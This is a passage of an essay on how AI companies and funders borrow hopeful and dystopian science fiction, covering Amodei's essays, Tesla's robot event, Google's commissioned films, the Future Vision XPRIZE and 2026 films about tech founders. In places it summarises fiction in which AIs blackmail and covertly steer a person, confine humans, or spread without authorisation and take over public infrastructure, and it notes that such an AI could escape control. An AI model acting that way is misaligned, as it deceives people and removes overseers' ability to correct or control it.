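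The Culture has no money and no poverty, and people live for centuries doing whatever they like. Superintelligent machines called Minds run everything, and nobody owns them. Banks, who was a socialist, considered the absence of private wealth essential to his utopia. But Musk, who borrowed the names of the Culture's spaceships, became the richest person in the world by owning companies, one of which builds AI.

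Musk has also named Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* as an inspiration, and his company xAI modelled its chatbot Grok on the guidebook in the story. In the story, the guidebook is a bestseller even though much of it is wrong. The story also includes a robot manufacturer that advertises its products as plastic pals. According to the guidebook, the manufacturer's marketing department will be first against the wall when the revolution comes.

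### Dario Amodei's essays

Anthropic's Dario Amodei took the title of his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan, in which computers free people from work and watch over them. Readers disagree about whether Brautigan was sincere. Amodei imagines what might happen if everything goes right, including 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He also warns against sounding like a propagandist for his company and against a "sci-fi" tone, which he thinks makes people take such predictions less seriously.

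Near the end, Amodei turns to *The Player of Games*. Its hero, Gurgeh, travels from the Culture to a cruel empire that chooses its rulers by a complicated game, and beats the emperor at it. Amodei thinks this illustrates how fairness and cooperation can win even in a contest designed for ruthless people. But Gurgeh goes only because an AI blackmails him, and other AIs use him to bring down the empire without telling him their plan. A reader could just as easily think the novel shows how machines would manage people who believe they are free.

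Amodei's later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), also begins with hopeful fiction, though it is mostly about dangers. In the film *Contact* (1997), an astronomer says the one question she would ask aliens is how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. Amodei uses the scene to ask whether people can do the same, and doesn't treat the aliens' survival as evidence that people will.

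### "We, Robot"

Tesla used fiction more as decoration at its "We, Robot" event in October 2024. The event took place at a Warner Bros. film studio in California, and its name plays on *I, Robot*. Guests rode in driverless cars around streets built for films, while humanoid robots danced and served drinks. Musk predicted that such a robot could walk the dog or look after the children. Tesla's staff were controlling some of the robots remotely, and one robot said so when a guest asked.

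Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) is a collection of stories about robots whose safety rules keep producing unexpected results. In the 2004 film, a company is about to put a robot in every home when its central computer orders the robots to confine people for their own good. The film's director, Alex Proyas, accused Elon Musk of copying his designs.

At the event, Musk showed a picture of a man in a ruined orange city to illustrate a future he didn't want. He mentioned *Blade Runner*, and the producers of *Blade Runner 2049* sued, alleging that Tesla had used AI to imitate their film after they had refused permission. Tesla's share price fell by about 9% the day after the event. Investors had wanted more detail about when the cars would go on sale and how they would make money.

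### What hopeful stories leave out

Quiet success is nearly worthless to a film-maker and extremely valuable to an advertiser, so the storytelling filter works differently on each. Suppose a home robot does a chore properly 80% of the time, fails 15% of the time and breaks something 5% of the time. If its maker is fifty times as likely to film a success as either of the other results, the share of successes in its advertisements is

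(0.80 × 50) / (0.80 × 50 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 40/40.2 ≈ 99.5%.

Customers see a robot that almost never fails because the company has chosen what to show them, even if nothing was faked.

Unlike advertisements, hopeful novels and series need conflict, and writers usually get it from something other than the helpful machine. The crew of the *Enterprise* fight aliens while the computer answers their questions, and Banks sent his characters out of the Culture to places where life was worse. The successful technology stays in the background, so writers don't have to explain what it cost to build, how often it failed along the way or who can overrule it. Dark stories have the opposite gap, because they show one computer rebelling and leave out the millions that work as intended.

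Viewers need to correct for films about killer machines and films about helpful ones in different ways. After a film about a killer machine, it makes sense to ask how many machines behave well, and after one about a helpful machine, who controls it and what happens to people who object.

### Google's AI on Screen

Google has paid for new stories as well as borrowing from existing ones. In *A short film program to explore AI on screen* (2025), it announced that it and Range Media Partners, a Hollywood talent and production company, would commission short films over 18 months about the "complex relationship between humanity and AI", including its emotional and ethical dilemmas. They hoped to turn some of the films into features. The announcement begins with the writer's childhood memories of the communicators in *Star Trek*.

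The films are about AI but "not made with AI", according to Google's *Building a community-led future for AI in film with Sundance Institute*. Google first announced two and expected to release both later in 2025. *Sweetwater*, which Sean Douglas wrote and his father Michael Keaton directed, is about a man who meets an AI hologram of his dead mother. *Lucid*, by Sammi Cohen, is about a couple who try to escape their suffocating lives with a device for sharing dreams.

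*Sweetwater* premiered at a cinema in New York. Google's *AI on Screen premiere* described *Lucid* as "coming soon", but the 18 months have now passed and it doesn't appear to have come out. *Sweetwater* has had few viewers. Google hoped it would play at festivals, and it reached HollyShorts in August 2026. According to Book and Film Globe's *Google’s AI Oscar-Bait Is Not the Only Place*, it had also played to likely Oscar voters the previous December, but it missed the shortlist, and there were no plans to stream it.

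Critics questioned Google's motive before seeing any of the films. Film Stories' *Google launches ‘AI on screen’ initiative* joked that Google wanted people to "stop worrying and learn to love" AI. It also repeated a Los Angeles Times report that the films would portray AI "in a less nightmarish light", an aim Google's announcement doesn't mention. But SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that 100 Zeros, Google's wider film initiative with Range, was partly meant to improve opinion of Google's technologies.

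Reviews of the film itself were kinder. *HollyShorts review* (2026), on loureviews.blog, called it a touching, old-fashioned ghost story. Book and Film Globe's review called it "not bad by any means" but sentimental, and dismissed the project as "AI agitprop" by Google and Keaton.

*Sweetwater* is half-hearted propaganda. The hologram has glitches, knows only what is public about the dead woman, and can't share her son's private memories. In *Michael Keaton and Sean Douglas on Exploring Memory, Presence & AI*, an interview with Friedtanzer, Douglas asked how faithful a copy could be when its maker had trained it mostly on her public performances. A fan builds the hologram without asking the family, but the film skips over a question that Book and Film Globe raised, whether a real family would be moved or would call a lawyer.

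The charge of propaganda is stronger against Google's commissioning than against the film itself. A company can give its writers complete freedom and still affect what audiences see by choosing which ideas to fund. Google could have answered much of the criticism by funding a story in which a search company's AI does harm and the company's executives cover it up.

### A prize for optimism

Google then backed a project with a more explicit purpose, the Future Vision XPRIZE, a $3.5 million competition for short science-fiction films or trailers that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis launched in March 2026. XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot* asked for "compelling, hopeful visions of humanity's technology-enabled future", so pessimistic films did not fit the brief. The software company Salesforce was another sponsor, and XPRIZE (2026) lists a Google vice president, Mira Lane, among the four judges.

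Diamandis was tired of films like *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina*. *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes his challenge to name "one positive movie about technology". The challenge is easy to meet because plenty of films feature friendly machines. Diamandis himself held up *Star Trek*, which has produced more than a dozen films.

The Moonshots website for his event makes a grander claim, that the future "almost always arrives first as a story", and cites the submarine, the video call and the trip to the moon. Like the lists of dystopian stories that came true, this list leaves out fictional inventions that nobody has built, such as the time machine.

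In September the judges of the Future Vision XPRIZE chose *The Gifted* from more than 2,500 entries. Mega (2026) reports in *AI-Made Sci-Fi Project The Gifted Wins $2.5M Future Vision XPRIZE* that the project's maker, who works under the name Jeff Synthesized, created the trailer with AI and will receive $2.5 million towards a full-length film. The story is about an eleven-year-old boy who rebuilds his dead mother from the texts, recordings and other traces she left.

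*Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026), a summary of Google's announcement, describes an AI that "quietly cares for his entire community". The synopsis in Republic's *The Gifted*, a page inviting the public to invest in the film, gives more of the plot. The mother wakes up in every phone in the county. One night she texts thirteen strangers and turns all the traffic lights on a road green to help a dying woman. The government decides she is the greatest threat it has ever faced and comes after her and anyone who helps her.

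Even a competition for hopeful films chose a story with a manhunt. The AI is kind, but the story still needs conflict, so the government becomes the villain. In the synopsis, which is an early draft and may change, an AI that nobody authorised has spread to thousands of devices and taken control of public infrastructure, much as the Entity does in *Mission: Impossible*. The audience trusts the mother because she was a loving person when she was alive. Real officials would have reason to worry, because nothing guarantees that a program trained on her emails would share her values, or keep them once it had so much power.

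XPRIZE acknowledged complaints about the contest's judging and removed some entries from its YouTube playlist, saying they were inconsistent with its values. The writer Daniel Pinchbeck, who grew up on *Star Trek* and Asimov, has some sympathy with the aim but calls the contest marketing for technology and AI at a time of growing discontent.

### The Torment Nexus

In November 2021 the comedy writer Alex Blechman posted a joke on Twitter. A science-fiction author explains that the Torment Nexus in his book was a cautionary tale. A technology company then proudly announces that it has built the Torment Nexus, from the classic novel *Don't Create The Torment Nexus*. Mark Zuckerberg had just renamed Facebook as Meta and promised to build the "metaverse", a word from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash* (1992). In that book people escape into a virtual world because companies and gangsters have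 taken over the real one. (Stephenson was one of the judges who chose *The Gifted*.)

The joke became shorthand for a serious complaint. Slashdot's *Why Does So Much New Technology Feel Inspired by Dystopian Sci-Fi Movies?* summarises a New York Times article in which Casey Michael Henry calls the industry "bizarrely unaware" that many of the ideas it borrows were satire or warnings. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of technology at the University of Washington, told the NZ Herald much the same about Musk's and Altman's favourite stories. She added that the fiction that alarms the public has fuelled optimism in Silicon Valley, where many people grew up on it.

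In a 2023 Scientific American article, the British science fiction novelist Charles Stross urged technology billionaires to stop trying to build the science fiction they read as children. He argued that writers like him invent futures to entertain people and earn a living, and that the genre inherited many of its political assumptions, such as a love of frontiers and lone geniuses, from a few early American editors. Rich readers who mistake these books for plans, he warned, will reproduce those assumptions along with the technology.

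But if writers only make up futures to entertain, their warnings deserve no more trust than their utopias. The Torment Nexus joke works only if the imaginary author was right that the invention was dangerous. Someone who laughs at it and then dismisses fears of Skynet as science fiction trusts fiction in one case but not the other. The better objection to a company that copies a dystopia is that the author described a specific way the product could go wrong, and the company should be able to explain why it won't.

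### The films of 2026

Hollywood has meanwhile lost interest in admiring the industry. Earlier films about founders, such as *Jobs* (2013), celebrated their ingenuity even when they were unpleasant people. Pandey (2026), in *Silicon Valley's horror shows*, counts four films about technology leaders in American cinemas this autumn:

- *The Social Reckoning*, Aaron Sorkin's drama about Mark Zuckerberg and the leak of Facebook's internal documents in 2021.
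- *Musk*, a four-hour documentary by Alex Gibney.
- *You Can See Everything*, a documentary about Elizabeth Holmes in the weeks before she went to prison for fraud at her blood-testing company, Theranos.
- *Artificial*, Luca Guadagnino's drama about Sam Altman, due out on Christmas Day.

The A.V. Club's *Hollywood's finally ready to show the true face of tech villains* compares the new on-screen tech founder to a Bond villain. Altman told CNBC that *Artificial* looked like "an awful movie", although he had seen only the trailer. In *Hollywood turns on big tech*, Sottile (2026) quotes WIRED editor Katie Drummond, who attributes the trend to resentment of very rich people who "foist technology" on everyone else. The subtitle of Chow's TIME article suggests that the films could harm the industry's plans for AI or backfire on Hollywood.

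These films are about who is in charge, and none of their plots needs a machine with desires of its own. They help correct the picture, because companies' favourite stories tend to avoid that subject. But the films also need villains. Pandey notes that Sorkin took liberties with the chronology, and a drama about one manipulative executive can make it look as if a nicer executive would solve the problem. Competition between companies, weak laws and impatient investors would still be there.

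### Do promises get an easier hearing than warnings?

Some people who warn about AI think there is a double standard, in which people ridicule dangers that resemble science fiction but get excited about products that do. In January 2026, for example, Huang complained about a "science fiction narrative" of doom and also announced that robotics had reached its "ChatGPT moment". Diamandis got a respectful hearing from Quiroz-Gutierrez, who reported his claim about the lack of positive films without naming a positive film. When Limp told Fortune in 2016 that Alexa would imitate a fictional computer, the interviewer moved on to another question.

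There are just as many examples on the other side. Film critics mocked AI on Screen as soon as Google announced it, Tesla's investors sold shares after a show of robots and driverless cars, and a well-known joke ridicules companies that copy science fiction. Some critics dismiss optimists and pessimists alike. West Coast Stat Views' *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026) calls them two sects of one movement that got its belief in godlike machines from postwar science fiction.

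The friendlier examples tend to involve modest claims. A talking computer extended technology that already existed in 2016, whereas human extinction is an extraordinary event, so a journalist might reasonably have questioned only the claim about extinction. Sceptical coverage of the industry has also grown. O'Mara calls the earlier attitude to technology "an ardent love affair" that ended fast, and a double standard that was obvious in 2014 may have weakened by now.

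*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) examined thirty years of New York Times coverage of AI and found it consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, though worries about loss of control had grown in recent years. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) found that nearly 60% of British news articles about AI were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. Both studies suggest that promises about AI used to get plenty of favourable coverage. But neither compared how often journalists dismissed promises and warnings as science fiction, and both predate ChatGPT. The claim of a double standard therefore still rests on examples, which either side can select to support its case.

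A better test would compare promises and warnings that need the same technology. Otherwise, a difference in treatment could simply mean that the warnings were more far-fetched.

| Technology that both require | Promise | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | It cures most diseases within ten years | It escapes its developers' control |
| AI that can imitate a particular person | A grieving son talks to his mother again | A criminal phones a mother in her son's voice |
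| AI with access to phones and traffic lights | It clears the road for an ambulance | It brings a city to a standstill |

Researchers could run the study as follows:

1. Collect promises and warnings about AI from speeches, interviews and company websites, and pair those that need the same technology in about the same number of years.
2. Find the news reports of each claim.
3. Have readers who don't know the purpose of the study record whether each report compares the claim to science fiction, and whether it does so as praise or to dismiss the claim.
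4. Record separately whether the report quotes a critic or asks for evidence, since a journalist can challenge a claim without mentioning fiction.

If journalists dismissed 10% of promises and 20% of warnings as science fiction, the researchers would need about 200 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Amodei's two essays would make a good first pair, because they have the same author, and the hopes in one and the fears in the other depend on much the same AI.

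Even with matched claims, it wouldn't necessarily be unfair to give promises somewhat more credit than warnings, because a company that promises a talking computer can spend billions of dollars to build one, and hardly anyone is trying to bring about a catastrophe. But this doesn't justify accepting that the money will buy superintelligence while calling only the dangers science fiction, because the warnings are about the same superintelligence.
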